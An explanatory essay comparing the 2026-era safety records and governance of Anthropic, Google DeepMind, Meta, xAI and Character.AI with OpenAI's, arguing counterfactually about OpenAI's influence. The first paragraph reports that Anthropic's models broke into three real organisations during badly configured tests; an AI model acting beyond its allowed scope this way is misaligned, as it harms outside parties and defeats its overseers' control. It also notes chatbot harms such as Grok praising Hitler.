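Anthropic's record in 2026 looks a lot like OpenAI's. In February it weakened its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company might now continue if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anadolu Agency reported that in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its governance is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's on paper, because a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of its directors.

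Google has nothing like OpenAI's nonprofit. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a majority of the votes at its parent company. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google turned them down in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. This supports OpenAI's defenders, since DeepMind's founders were also worried about AI and ended up with less protection than OpenAI's nonprofit has. The two companies are closer in their day-to-day conduct. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report for it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without one.

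Meta let anyone download its Llama models, which made their safeguards easy to remove. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, days after its chatbot praised Hitler. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit company in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

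The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade the companies on safety in July 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades came out before the restructuring and the break-ins, but they roughly agree with the other evidence. OpenAI has been better than some rivals, but its advantage is smallest on preventing existential catastrophe, the danger its founders said they feared most.

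### Rivals that OpenAI helped create

Most of these companies would have been different without OpenAI, and xAI and Anthropic might not exist, so a defender can't simply put one of them in OpenAI's place. OpenAI looks good next to xAI, but Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI and disliking ChatGPT. If xAI is the kind of careless company that OpenAI's founding was supposed to keep out of the race, the founding failed to do that. Anthropic makes OpenAI look worse, but Anthropic's founders learned at OpenAI how to build large models and what they wanted to do differently.

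Google also changed after pressure from ChatGPT led it to release its own chatbot. When Google published safety reports late in 2025, it was already competing with OpenAI, so its conduct then is weak evidence of how it would have behaved without that competition.

OpenAI may also have influenced its rivals to behave better than a company in its place would have. Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies in 2023 for testing models for dangerous abilities, and Google, Meta and xAI followed with their own over the next two years. Without the first two policies as examples, a company in OpenAI's place might not have published one.

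Character.AI is less affected by this problem, because it is older than ChatGPT. Its record gives some reason to think another company would have done badly in OpenAI's place. Families sued it after teenagers who had used its chatbots killed themselves, and in late 2025 it stopped letting children have open-ended conversations with the chatbots. But OpenAI also faces lawsuits over suicides, as Mint notes, so its founders' fear of AI doesn't seem to have prevented the ordinary harms of a popular chatbot. Character.AI's record is not much evidence about extinction, because in 2024 the company stopped trying to build the most powerful models.

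The company most likely to take OpenAI's place may have been Google, moving more slowly. Second Thoughts describes Google's many established products as "more of an entanglement than a leg up" in the AI race. Musk feared that Google would be careless and far ahead. But if Google was in no hurry to release anything, it could have been safer than OpenAI despite being careless, even if everyone at OpenAI had been more careful.
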